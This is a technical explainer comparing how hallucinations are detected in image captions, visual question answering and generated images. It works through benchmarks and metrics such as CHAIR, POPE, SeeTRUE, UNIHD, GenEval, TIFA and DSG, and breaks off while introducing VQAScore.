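# Detecting hallucinations in text-to-image generation, compared with captioning and visual question answering

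## What is being detected in captions, visual answers and generated images

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written prompt. The image can look convincing and still be wrong, for example because an object is missing or a famous building has the wrong shape. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, and a program that flags them is a hallucination detector. They borrowed the term and many of the methods from work on the opposite problem, in which a model writes text about a given image.

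The opposite problem, writing text about an image, has two standard forms. In captioning, a model describes an image, and in visual question answering, it answers a question about one. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text, now do both. A hallucination in a caption is typically an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a woman on the phone, which a model captioned as showing her sitting on a bench, though there is no bench. In visual question answering, a hallucination is an answer that fits the question but not the image. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example in which a model was asked "What is on the phone screen?" and answered "A text message from a friend", which is a likely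 guess without seeing the image but was wrong.

In computer vision, "hallucination" was at first almost a compliment. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) wanted to enlarge the tiny faces that surveillance cameras record. Their program learned from several hundred portraits how brightness tends to change at each position in a frontal face, and used this to enlarge images from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote. On faces, the program did much better than ordinary interpolation. On a mixed set of pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse, presumably because what it had learned about faces did not apply.

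Many VLM errors also come from adding things that usually accompany what is visible. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) examined the objects that four VLMs invented when describing photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which people have marked 80 kinds of everyday object. Between 42 and 55 per cent of the invented objects, depending on the model, were among the ten most common kinds in the collection. Baker and Kanade succeeded by producing plausible detail, but invented objects mislead someone who reads a caption to learn what is in the photograph.

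### One mismatch, two directions

Suppose an image shows a bowl holding two red apples and an orange, and the text that goes with it is "a bowl with three red apples". The text is wrong if it is a caption for the image, but the image is wrong if a generator produced it from the text. A program given only the pair could detect the mismatch but could not determine which half is wrong, because that depends on which came first. The half that came first is the reference, which the output is checked against. The reference is the input image for captions and visual answers, the prompt for generated images, and in some cases knowledge of the world.

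The missing third apple is an unmet requirement because the prompt asks for it. The orange is harder to classify. A caption can leave it out without being wrong, since captions are summaries and, as Rohrbach and colleagues point out, people do not generally expect them to cover every object in the scene. In a generated image, however, the orange is added content that the prompt neither states nor implies. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) treats hallucination as a dimension separate from alignment with the prompt.

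Some work on image generation defines hallucination without reference to a prompt. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) defines it as an image that lies completely outside the range of the training data, such as a hand with an extra finger. Diffusion models, which many current generators use, produce an image by removing noise step by step. In the paper's simplest case, a model trained without prompts on plain geometric shapes generated combinations of shapes that never appeared in its training images. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the same kind of fault under the name of structural hallucination. A six-fingered hand may match every word of a prompt, so a detector that only compares the image with the prompt can miss it.

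### Faithfulness, factuality and three levels of error

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination, in both image-to-text and text-to-image generation, as an inconsistency between the output and either the input or established world knowledge. An output that contradicts the input, such as three apples when the input has two, is a faithfulness hallucination, and one that contradicts world knowledge is a factuality hallucination. If a generator produced red apples for the prompt "a bowl of Granny Smith apples", the image would not contradict the prompt, which doesn't mention colour, but it would be a factuality hallucination because Granny Smith apples are green. The survey's own image-to-text example is a VLM that identifies a picture of the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids.

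Ji and colleagues, writing about text, note that some authors took the source document itself as the "fact", which leaves no difference between the two terms. The distinction can also be hard to draw within the survey's own scheme. One of its factuality examples is a generated X-ray that shows an abdomen instead of the expected lungs, which could just as well count as a failure to follow the prompt.

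The survey by Chen and colleagues divides faithfulness errors into three levels, which are the same for text and images. Object-level errors concern an object's type, number or location. Attribute-level errors concern properties such as colour or shape; the survey shows a triangular clock drawn for a prompt that specified an oval one. Scene-level errors concern relations between objects, events or the setting as a whole. In the bowl example, the wrong number of apples is an object-level error. Green apples in place of red ones would be an attribute-level error, and apples lying beside the bowl would be a scene-level error.

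Li and colleagues group number with attributes and positions as "fine-grained" matters and leave all three out of their measurements of object hallucination. A model can therefore miscount constantly and still have a low rate of "object hallucination" in their sense.

### CHAIR and POPE

The oldest widely used check on captions is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the objects that a caption mentions with the objects that people have recorded in the photograph. The program splits the caption into words, makes each word singular and uses a list of synonyms to map it onto one of the 80 MSCOCO kinds, so that "player" becomes "person". It takes care that a "hot dog" does not also count as a dog. The list of objects really present combines the marked outlines in MSCOCO with the captions people wrote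 for the same photograph, because either source alone made correct captions look wrong. MSCOCO has a label for "dining table", for instance, and none for the coffee tables that people also call tables. Two rates follow:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of hallucinated objects}}{\text{number of objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{number of captions}}$$

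The caption about the woman mentions a woman, a phone and a bench. One of the three is absent from the photograph, so CHAIR$_i$ is 0.33, and CHAIR$_s$ is 1 because the only caption in the sample contains an error. The captioning models of 2018 mentioned an absent object in 7.4 to 17.7 per cent of their captions on the usual test set, depending on the model. The scores then in use were not reliably lower for captions with such errors. CIDEr, which scores captions by their similarity to ones written by people, gave the bench caption 0.87 and a correct caption of the same photograph 0.54. Training a model directly for a high CIDEr score often made it hallucinate more.

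Both CHAIR rates are zero for the caption "a bowl with three red apples" because the photograph contains the two objects mentioned, a bowl and an apple. The rates would still be zero if the caption said the apples were green or next to the bowl.

Li and colleagues applied CHAIR to the VLMs of 2023 and found a different weakness, which was that the result depended heavily on the wording of the request. LLaVA mentioned an absent object in 32.7 per cent of its captions when asked for "a short caption" and in 62.7 per cent when asked for "a brief description". Longer texts have more room for mistakes. They therefore replaced captions with yes/no questions in a benchmark called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). It uses 500 MSCOCO photographs and asks six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions are about objects that are present and three about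 objects that are absent. The absent objects are either drawn at random, chosen from the most common objects in the collection, or chosen from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. The last method, called adversarial, is usually the hardest for the models. For the bowl, the "yes" questions would concern the bowl, an apple and the orange, and an adversarial "no" question might concern a banana. The questions test only whether an object is present, so a model that wrongly counted three apples could still answer all six correctly.

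POPE's main score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the objects really present to which it answers "yes". F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Because half the questions have the answer "yes", a model that always answers "yes" gets a precision of 50, a recall of 100 and an F1 of 66.7. One of the 2023 models, MultiModal-GPT, did this on two of the three versions, and LLaVA came close, answering "yes" to at least 95 per cent of the questions. A model that nearly always answers "yes" will have an F1 of about 67 however the question is worded. This weakens one of the arguments for POPE, which is that LLaVA's F1 hardly changed across the four wordings Li and colleagues tested, while its CHAIR$_i$ changed a good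 deal.

POPE's answer key also contains errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-examine all 500 photographs. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3 per cent were wrong (a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli) and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. Only 1.7 per cent of the "no" answers were wrong. With the corrected key, the model that had led the average ranking by F1 dropped to tenth place out of 17. By then, many models answered more than 90 per cent of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly. *DASH* (2025) found that much of the remaining error was label noise and concluded that POPE is saturated. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), no single measure of faithfulness has become standard, and researchers still report CHAIR and POPE alongside more specialised tests.

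Neither check carries over easily to generated images, because both rely on photographs whose contents people have already annotated. Nobody has annotated a newly generated image, and the prompt cannot replace annotations because it describes only what should be there. Software can list the objects instead, though this can change the results. Li and colleagues rebuilt POPE using an automatic segmentation tool, which outlines and names the objects in a picture, in place of the human annotations. The ranking of the three models they tested mostly held, but on the adversarial questions MiniGPT-4's F1 fell from 71.4 to 62.7, which put it behind LLaVA, even though LLaVA answered "yes" 99 per cent of the time.

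### Flagging an error and scoring the detector

CHAIR and POPE were designed to rank models. A CHAIR$_s$ of 8.4 per cent summarises a captioning model's errors over thousands of photographs, so it can't be used to decide whether to trust a particular caption. Detection means deciding whether a single output contains an error, and preferably where, given its reference. Many detectors check claims, which are small statements that an image can satisfy or fail. "A bowl with three red apples" yields three claims: there is a bowl, there are three apples, and the apples are red. If the image shows a bowl with the wrong number of red apples, only the claim about the number fails.

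A benchmark for detectors, unlike one for models, therefore needs a fixed set of outputs with a human verdict on each, and it measures how often the detector's verdicts match. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction in its comparison of datasets, listing POPE as a benchmark for models and its own MHaluBench as a benchmark for detectors. MHaluBench contains 200 captions, 200 visual answers and 220 generated images, and is meant for detectors that handle both image-to-text and text-to-image output. The older checks can also be used to test detectors. *MetaToken* (2024) uses CHAIR to label every object in a caption as true or hallucinated, then compares the detector's output with those labels. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) tests its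 detector with POPE questions and 9,000 more drawn from Pascal VOC, another annotated collection. Here the annotations are used only to score the detector, and a detector that needed them to run would be useless on a new image.

For a detector, precision is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated claims that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A detector that always gives the same verdict can still have a high F1 on one class, so many studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 on hallucinated claims and the F1 on correct claims, on a scale from 0 to 100. If half the claims are hallucinated, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.7 on hallucinated claims and 0 on correct ones, so its macro-F1 is 33.3. The gap between the two F1 scores was smaller when Chen, Wang and colleagues had an early version of Google's Gemini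 check claims about generated images without any worked examples. Its verdict was right on 58 per cent of the claims, but it caught only a quarter of the hallucinated ones. Its F1 was 36.9 on hallucinated claims and 69.1 on correct claims, for a macro-F1 of 53.0.

Other detectors produce a score, such as confidence that a claim is correct, and leave the user to choose the cut-off below which a claim counts as hallucinated. Precision and recall depend on that cut-off, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong claim, so the AUROC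 is 83, compared with 50 for random guessing.

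## The view that both directions are one matching task

On one view, a hallucination detector only has to decide whether an image and a text match. It does not need to know which of the two a model generated, because the user already knows that and so knows which one to correct.

The main argument for this view is that the two directions produce the same faulty pairs of image and text. A captioning model can describe a green cup as "a red cup", and a generator can draw a green cup for the prompt "a red cup". The survey by Chen, Min and colleagues sorts errors in both directions into the same three levels and names common causes, which are that models connect images and words imperfectly and that their training data is biased or insufficient. The same tools should also work on both, since an object detector that can count apples in a photograph can count them in a generated image. Recent work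 often assumes the grouping without arguing for it. The literature review in *VIGIL* (2026), a paper on placing pictured objects in new scenes, puts detectors for captioning and for image generation under one heading, "text-image alignment".

### SeeTRUE

In *What You See is What You Read?*, Yarom, Bitton and colleagues (2023) argued that studying the two directions separately was holding back progress on both. Because images usually show more than a text mentions, they called a pair aligned if the image accurately shows every detail in the text. An image of three red apples and an orange in a bowl is therefore aligned with "a bowl with three red apples". The definition comes from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Here the image is always the premise and the text always the hypothesis, whichever of them a model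 made.

Their benchmark, SeeTRUE, contains 31,855 image-text pairs from seven test sets, each with a human label of aligned or not aligned. Two sets combine human-written text with photographs, and three combine it with generated images. In the sixth, COCO-Con, the language model PaLM altered captions of photographs to contradict the image, for example by changing a knife beside some carrots to a spoon. The seventh, PickaPic-Con, combines generated images with captions from the VLM BLIP2, some of which PaLM altered in the same way.

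Yarom and colleagues asked three crowd workers about every pair in the sets they built themselves: "Does the image present all the details described in the text correctly?" All three agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, against 25 per cent expected by chance. The workers did not need to know whether a model had produced the image or the text to answer the question. This is good evidence that people can judge both kinds of pair by one standard.

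However, SeeTRUE is a better test for generated images than for captions. Its generated images contain mistakes that generators made, but its wrong texts about photographs come from people or from PaLM, not from a captioning model that misread the picture. Only PickaPic-Con has text from a captioning model, and its images are generated rather than photographs.

### VQ2 and the entailment model

Yarom and colleagues proposed two detectors. The first, VQ2, turns the text into questions and puts them to a VLM. Given the text "two girls are sitting on some grass", it works as follows:

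1. A grammar parser picks out phrases that could be answers, such as "some grass".
2. A language model writes a question for each answer, here "what are the girls sitting on?"
3. Another language model answers the question from the text alone. If its answer differs too much from the original phrase, VQ2 discards the question.
4. VQ2 rewrites the question and answer as a single yes/no question, which asks whether "some grass" is the true answer for this image.
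5. The VLM PaLI looks at the image, and VQ2 records the probability it gives to "yes".

The score for a text $T$ and an image $I$ is the average over the $M$ yes/no questions $q'_j$ that remain:

$$\text{VQ}^2(T, I) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} P(\text{yes} \mid q'_j, I)$$

No step depends on where the text or the image came from. But because the score is an average, one wrong detail lowers it less in a longer text. If the VLM gives 0.95 to each correct detail and 0.05 to a wrong one, a text with one wrong detail scores 0.65 if it has three details and 0.86 if it has ten. The individual probabilities are more useful for finding the error. Three of the authors checked whether the question with the lowest probability identified the main mismatch, and it did for 88 per cent of the contradictory pairs from COCO-Con and 74 per cent of those from DrawBench, one of the sets of generated images.

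The second detector skips the questions. Yarom and colleagues trained PaLI and BLIP2 to answer "Does this image entail the description", followed by the full text, with yes or no. The score compares the probabilities of the two answers. They trained one version on 40,000 pairs from SNLI-VE, which has only photographs and human-written sentences, and another version of PaLI on about 110,000 pairs that also included generated images and altered captions. The table gives the AUROC of VQ2 and of both versions of PaLI, as reported in *What You See is What You Read?*

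| Test set | Text | Images | VQ2 | PaLI trained on SNLI-VE only | PaLI trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE | human | photographs | 88.0 | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| Winoground | human | photographs | 63.5 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| DrawBench | human | generated | 82.6 | 82.8 | 86.8 |
| EditBench | human | generated | 73.6 | 65.5 | 77.2 |
| COCO t2i | human | generated | 83.4 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| COCO-Con | altered by PaLM | photographs | 87.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
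| PickaPic-Con | BLIP2 and PaLM | generated | 81.7 | 83.7 | 85.9 |
| Average | | | 80.0 | 79.7 | 82.9 |

If matching is one task, a detector trained only on photographs should also work on generated images. The 2023 versions of PaLI are long out of date, but the one trained only on photographs largely did. Without this training, PaLI had an AUROC of 60.2 on DrawBench and 53.3 on COCO t2i, and training on photographs alone raised these to 82.8 and 77.7. Adding generated images to the training data helped further on all four sets that contain them, most of all on EditBench, which had no training pairs of its own. It did not help on COCO-Con, whose images are photographs, and Yarom and colleagues suggested that the difference in image type might be the reason.

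Training BLIP2 on SNLI-VE, a dataset of photographs, lowered its AUROC on three of the four sets of generated images, including a drop from 76.9 to 66.9 on PickaPic-Con. Even if both directions are one matching task, a model can therefore still need training examples of both photographs and generated images.

Both detectors did worst on Winoground, which consists of photographs and human-written captions. Each item has two images and two captions that use nearly the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". VQ2 matched both images to their captions in 30.5 per cent of the items, a record at the time, compared with 85.5 per cent for people. As the matching view would predict, the difficulty came from the relation between the objects, not the direction of the task.

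### How UNIHD checks a claim

VQ2 relies on one VLM to look at the image. UNIHD, the detector that Chen, Wang and colleagues introduced together with MHaluBench, gives the VLM other tools to consult. It also makes the matching view explicit. Its input is a pair

$$a = \{v, x\}$$

in which $v$ is an image that a model either received or produced, and $x$ is the text that the model either wrote about the image or received as a prompt. The text contains claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and the detector labels each one as hallucinatory or not and gives a reason. In this scheme, checking a text that has no image is just the case in which $v$ is empty.

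UNIHD works in four steps. One of the paper's examples pairs a picture of two athletes with a text that includes a claim about the uniform of the athlete on the right.

**Extracting claims.** A VLM, either GPT-4V or Gemini, splits the text into claims, one of which concerns the uniform's colour. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead tested with the claims already prepared for MHaluBench, so their results exclude any errors the VLM would make at this step.

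The VLM selects the tools each claim needs and writes their inputs. For the claim about the uniform, it lists two objects to find, "athlete" and "uniform", and writes the question "What color is the uniform of the athlete on the right side?" It writes "none" for the other two tools, which read text in the image and search the web.

The tools that have a query all run at the same time. Grounding DINO, an object detector that can search for any object by name, finds two athletes and two uniforms and returns their coordinates. UNIHD has no separate tool for attributes, so it sends the question about colour back to the same VLM. For other claims, a program called MAERec reads any writing in the picture, and a Google search returns short extracts from web pages.

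To reach a verdict, the VLM receives the image, the whole list of claims and all the evidence. The coordinates help it identify the athlete on the right. If the uniform's colour doesn't match the claim, the VLM should label the claim hallucinatory and explain why.

The instructions for the last step include worked examples for both directions. In the captioning example, a claim mentions five people swimming, but the object detector found only four. In the image-generation example, the prompt asks for a car with "Hello World" on its side, but the text reader found "worlld". Both claims count as hallucinations, the second because UNIHD's rules treat a single wrong letter as a conflict.

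Chen, Wang and colleagues measured what the tools contributed by comparing UNIHD with the same VLMs given two worked examples but no tools. The tools improved the detection of errors in written text and in facts, where they supply something the VLM lacked, such as an accurate reading of small letters or a web page about where Fanta was invented. Detection of attribute errors hardly improved, probably because the "tool" for attributes is the VLM itself, so the same model checks the colour of the athlete's uniform twice.

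The paper also shows two ways UNIHD fails. Sometimes a tool returns wrong or useless evidence, and the VLM relies on it and reaches a wrong verdict. In other cases the evidence is right, but GPT-4V doesn't change its initial judgment. Better tools would reduce only the first kind of failure. To reduce the second, the VLM would have to give more weight to evidence that contradicts its initial judgment, but not so much that it accepts a bad tool's mistakes.

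### Later detectors for both directions

Other designs treat the image and the text even more alike. The Cross-graph Siamese Network, which Chen, Min and colleagues describe in their survey, converts each into a graph of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A trained network compares the two graphs, and a language model determines whether the differences amount to hallucinations.

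*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends UNIHD's approach to video and sound. For images, it uses a newer version of Grounding DINO to check objects in both directions, and it has three VLMs vote on attributes, relations and events. The vote replaces UNIHD's single VLM where it was weakest, although it cannot correct an error that all three models share. Removing the vote lowered macro-F1 by 5.3 points for both captions and generated images, so it was about equally useful in both directions.

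Yang and colleagues also found the same order of difficulty in images, video and sound. Errors about objects were the easiest to detect, followed by errors about attributes, events and relations. They concluded that difficulty depends mainly on how many things a claim combines, more than on the medium, as one would expect if checking an image against a text is the same task whether the image or the text came first. They also reviewed 50 wrong verdicts per task. Most of the errors on images involved small or partly hidden objects, or slight differences in attributes, which suggests that the image tasks share a limit.

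### Using generated images to test captioning models

If a prompt and the image drawn from it form the same kind of pair as a caption and its photograph, an image generator can produce test material for captioning models. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator this way to test for objects outside the 80 kinds that CHAIR recognises. Guitars are not among those 80, so under CHAIR a captioning model can mention a guitar that isn't in the picture without penalty. CHAIR's list of synonyms also causes errors. It treats "goose" and "duck" as the same object because both are birds, and it accepts a caption that mentions a man when the picture shows a child.

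To build their benchmark, OpenCHAIR, Ben-Kish and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to write new captions in the style of MSCOCO but with more varied objects, such as a green emerald on a rock in a cave. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to create an image for each caption. This produced about 5,000 pairs, and they removed the 3 per cent in which the image did not match the caption or looked poor. The images cover about 2,400 kinds of object, of which 22 per cent appear only once.

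The benchmark tests a captioning model by having it describe generated images and then extracting the objects it mentions. A language model reads the original caption, which served as the image's prompt, and decides whether an image with that caption would contain each object. The benchmark calculates its hallucination rate as CHAIR$_i$ does, counting each "no" as a hallucinated object. The prompt thus replaces the human annotations that CHAIR needs.

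Ben-Kish and colleagues compared these decisions with their own for more than 400 objects per benchmark, using captions from four models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real objects and on hallucinated ones. OpenCHAIR reached 93 to 95 per cent, depending on the captioning model, and CHAIR reached 77 to 90 per cent.

The prompt is an imperfect substitute, because a generator both adds things and leaves things out. If Stable Diffusion XL adds an orange to a bowl of apples, OpenCHAIR can penalize a captioning model for correctly mentioning the orange. Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If the generator instead omits a spoon that the prompt asked for and nobody notices, a captioning model that invents the spoon will pass. OpenCHAIR's accuracy therefore depends on how closely its generator follows the prompt, although manual filtering helps to some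 extent.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *AdaIAT* (2026), which tests a method for reducing hallucinations in captions, uses 2,000 of its images and lets the language model call an object "uncertain". The rate then leaves out the uncertain objects:

$$C_O = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{hallucinated objects} + \text{real objects}}$$

This could remove some of the unfair penalties on a captioning model, provided the language model's answer is "uncertain" when the prompt does not mention an object.

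Generated images are also useful as test material because a VLM cannot have seen them in training. The survey by Chen, Min and colleagues gives this as one reason for VHtest, a benchmark that starts from images on which VLMs are likely to hallucinate and uses a generator to make similar ones. Conversely, TIFA and VQAScore use VLMs to check generated images.

### What a failed round trip proves

Image2Text2Image, described by Chen, Min and colleagues, uses both kinds of model on every image. A captioning model describes a photograph, and a diffusion model draws a new image from the description. An image encoder converts both pictures into lists of numbers that represent their content, and the program measures how similar the lists are. Low similarity suggests that the caption was poor. The main advantage is that no one has to write a reference caption. *A Novel Evaluation Framework for Image2Text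 Generation* (2024) uses the same loop and includes a set of human-rated captions to check whether its scores agree with people's judgement.

A round trip can also start from text. HRS-Bench, another benchmark in the survey, uses a model to caption each generated image and compares the caption with the original prompt.

When the new image differs from the photograph, it is hard to tell which model made a mistake. Suppose the photograph shows two red apples and an orange in a bowl, and the image generated from its caption shows three red apples. The captioning model may have miscounted, or it may have described the fruit correctly and the generator got it wrong. It is also possible that neither made a mistake, since "a bowl of fruit" is a true caption, but a generator could draw bananas for it. Errors can also cancel out, as when the captioning model counts three apples and the generator draws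 only two.

*Image Regeneration* (2024) uses nearly the same procedure as Image2Text2Image, but grades the generator instead of the captioning model. Its program, ImageRepainter, has a generator try repeatedly to reproduce a given image, with guidance from a language model, and takes the remaining differences as a measure of the generator's quality. Since the two methods use a low similarity score to fault different models, which model it should count against is still an open question.

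A made-up example shows how much this matters for detection. Suppose a captioning model makes an error in 10 per cent of its captions and a generator in 30 per cent of its images, independently of each other, and any error makes the round trip fail. Then the share of trips that fail is

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.37$$

The caption is wrong in only 10 of every 37 failed trips, so a detector that flagged the caption after each failure would have a precision of 27 per cent.

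Round trips are more suitable for ranking models over many images than for deciding whether one particular caption is wrong. With the same generator, a captioning model that makes errors in 20 per cent of its captions would fail 44 per cent of its round trips, so the better model would still rank higher. This assumes that the generator copes equally well with both models' captions, which it might not if one model writes long sentences that the generator cannot follow. For checking a single caption, comparing it directly with the photograph is better because it leaves the generator out, although the VLM that makes the comparison can still be mistaken.

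### Where the claims come from

The main objection to the matching view is that UNIHD seems to check different things in the two directions, because its first step takes claims from different places. For a caption, it takes them from the model's output and checks whether they are all true of the input image. For a generated image, it takes them from the user's prompt and checks whether they all appear in the output.

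A defender of the view can reply that in both directions the detector checks whether an image agrees with each claim in a text. The instructions that Chen, Wang and colleagues give the VLM for its verdict support this. One set is for captions and the other for generated images, but both list the same four things to check (objects, attributes, written text and facts), with the same definitions and the same rules for using evidence. Apart from the worked examples, the main difference is the stated source of the claims, which is a VLM in one set and a person in the other. The entailment model of Yarom and colleagues does not even receive information about the source.

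The reply is convincing about how a detector judges a claim, but it does not show that the detector receives all the claims it should. Yang and colleagues define an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input does not support. Applying this definition to a generated image would mean extracting claims from the image, but their program extracts them from the prompt, as UNIHD does. If a captioning model mentions an orange that is not in the photograph, "there is an orange" becomes a claim and the detector can reject it. But if an image generator adds an orange to a requested bowl of apples, the detector never checks for it because no claim from the prompt mentions an orange.

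## The view that a hallucination is an unmet requirement of the prompt

Failing to detect an unrequested orange is a gap in the checking only if the orange counts as an error, and many researchers do not count it as one. They define a hallucination in a generated image as a requirement of the prompt that the image fails to meet, such as the missing third apple. For instance, Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the term in *InfiHall-Bench* for anything in an image that contradicts or omits a requirement stated in the prompt.

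The view suits the way people use generators. The prompt "a bowl with three red apples" does not mention the table, the light or the camera angle, so the generator has to make these up, and it would be odd to call them all errors. In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) welcome artistic freedom in human artists but want a generator's images to follow the request closely. A request also states a finite number of things, so it is practical to check an image against it. Eight of the eleven text-to-image benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' survey test images only against the prompt. Researchers built most of these methods to rank generators, but each method scores one image at a time, so it can also be used to detect hallucinations.

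### CLIPScore and the order of words

The usual measure before these lists was CLIPScore, which compares the whole image with the whole prompt. It relies on CLIP, a model that converts an image or a text into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers representing its content. Matching images and texts get similar embeddings. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding $e_I$ and the prompt's embedding $e_T$:

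$$\text{CLIPScore}(T, I) = \frac{e_I \cdot e_T}{\lVert e_I \rVert \, \lVert e_T \rVert}$$

The text embedding captures which things a prompt mentions much better than how they are connected. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, describe CLIP's text encoder as a "bag of words" that confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". If two sentences have nearly the same embedding, any image gets nearly the same score for both, and no cut-off can separate the right image from the wrong one. On Winoground, whose paired captions use nearly the same words, CLIPScore matched both images to their captions in 7.8 per cent of the items, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from random guessing. CLIPScore does worse than guessing because an image that scores higher for one caption tends to score higher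 for the other too.

CLIPScore is also hard to interpret. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) notes that a score of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. The score also doesn't show which part of the prompt is missing from the image.

### GenEval: checking with an object detector

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, replaced the single comparison with separate checks. Their benchmark has 553 prompts made from templates, such as "a photo of three cups", and it tests for up to four things:

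1. Presence. Mask2Former, an object detector trained on MSCOCO photographs, finds and outlines the objects in the image. A detection normally counts if its confidence is above 0.3.
2. Count. The number of detected objects must equal the number in the prompt, which is two, three or four. Here the confidence must be above 0.9, because the object detector otherwise reports too many objects of the same kind.
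3. Position. The program compares the centres of the two objects' boxes. One object counts as "left of" the other only if the distance between them is large enough for their size.
4. Colour. The program cuts out the object, replaces the background with plain grey and has CLIP choose the best-fitting colour.

CLIP is good enough for the last step because only one object remains in the picture, so there is no other object whose colour it could confuse with this one's. If $c_k$ is 1 when the image passes check $k$ and 0 when it fails, the score for an image with $K$ checks is

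$$\text{GenEval}(T, I) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} c_k$$

A single failure therefore makes the whole image wrong. GenEval averages these results within each of six tasks and then across the tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval's verdicts with human judgements of 1,200 images, two-thirds of them generated. The verdicts matched the human judgements 83 per cent of the time, close to the 88 per cent agreement between people. CLIPScore reached only 80 per cent, even with the best cut-off for each task, and was 22 points behind GenEval on counting. GenEval's mistakes involved objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art. Its greater limitation was its vocabulary, because the object detector recognises only the 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO and the checks don't cover materials, actions or weather.

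### TIFA: writing questions from the prompt

Hu and colleagues removed the fixed vocabulary by checking images with questions. A language model, GPT-3, extracts the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. For the element "three" in "a photo of three dogs", the questions are "are there three dogs?", with the expected answer "yes", and "how many dogs are there?", with a choice of numbers. A second language model then answers every question from the prompt alone, and TIFA discards those on which the two models disagree. Finally, a VLM answers the remaining $N$ questions from the image. The score is the share of its answers $\hat{A}_i$ that match the expected answers $A_i$:

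$$\text{TIFA}(T, I) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{A}_i = A_i]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. In the 2023 tests, TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. The failed questions also show which element is missing. Hu and colleagues published 25,829 questions for 4,081 prompts so that different laboratories could test their generators on the same set.

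### DSG: questions that depend on one another

Cho and colleagues found that many of these questions were poorly made. For 30 prompts, experts judged that 78.5 per cent of TIFA's questions were about a single fact, and that only 65.4 per cent did not overlap with another question. For "a chair in the corner on a boat", TIFA's questions include both "is this a boat?" and "what type of vehicle is this?", so the boat counts twice. The answers could also contradict each other. A VLM shown an image generated for "a car playing soccer" answered that there was no car, and then that the car was playing soccer.

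Their alternative, the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who analysed the meaning of sentences by breaking them down into simple propositions. A language model splits the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false and turns each into a yes/no question. It then lists which questions depend on which others. "Is the cup green?" depends on "is there a cup?", so if the VLM answers that there is no cup, the question about its colour is void and counts as failed, whatever the VLM says about it. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the VLM answers "yes" to question $i$ and 0 if it answers "no", and let $P(i)$ be the set of questions on which question $i$ depends. Then

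$$s_i = a_i \prod_{j \in P(i)} s_j, \qquad \text{DSG}(T, I) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

On the same 30 prompts, experts judged 96.5 per cent of DSG's questions to be about a single fact and 97.5 per cent to be unique. The VLM PaLI matched people's answers to individual questions 73.8 per cent of the time with the dependencies and 65.2 per cent without them. The correlation with people's ratings of whole images hardly changed, at 0.571 and 0.570. The dependencies are therefore more useful for locating an error than for grading the image.

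*Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) labels each wrong answer as an object, attribute or relation hallucination.

### VQAScore: a single question

Lin and colleagues went back to one comparison, but had a VLM make it. Their VQAScore is the probability that the VLM gives to "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt:

$$\text{VQAScore}(T, I) = P(\text{yes} \mid I, \text{"Does this figure show '}T\text{'?"})$$

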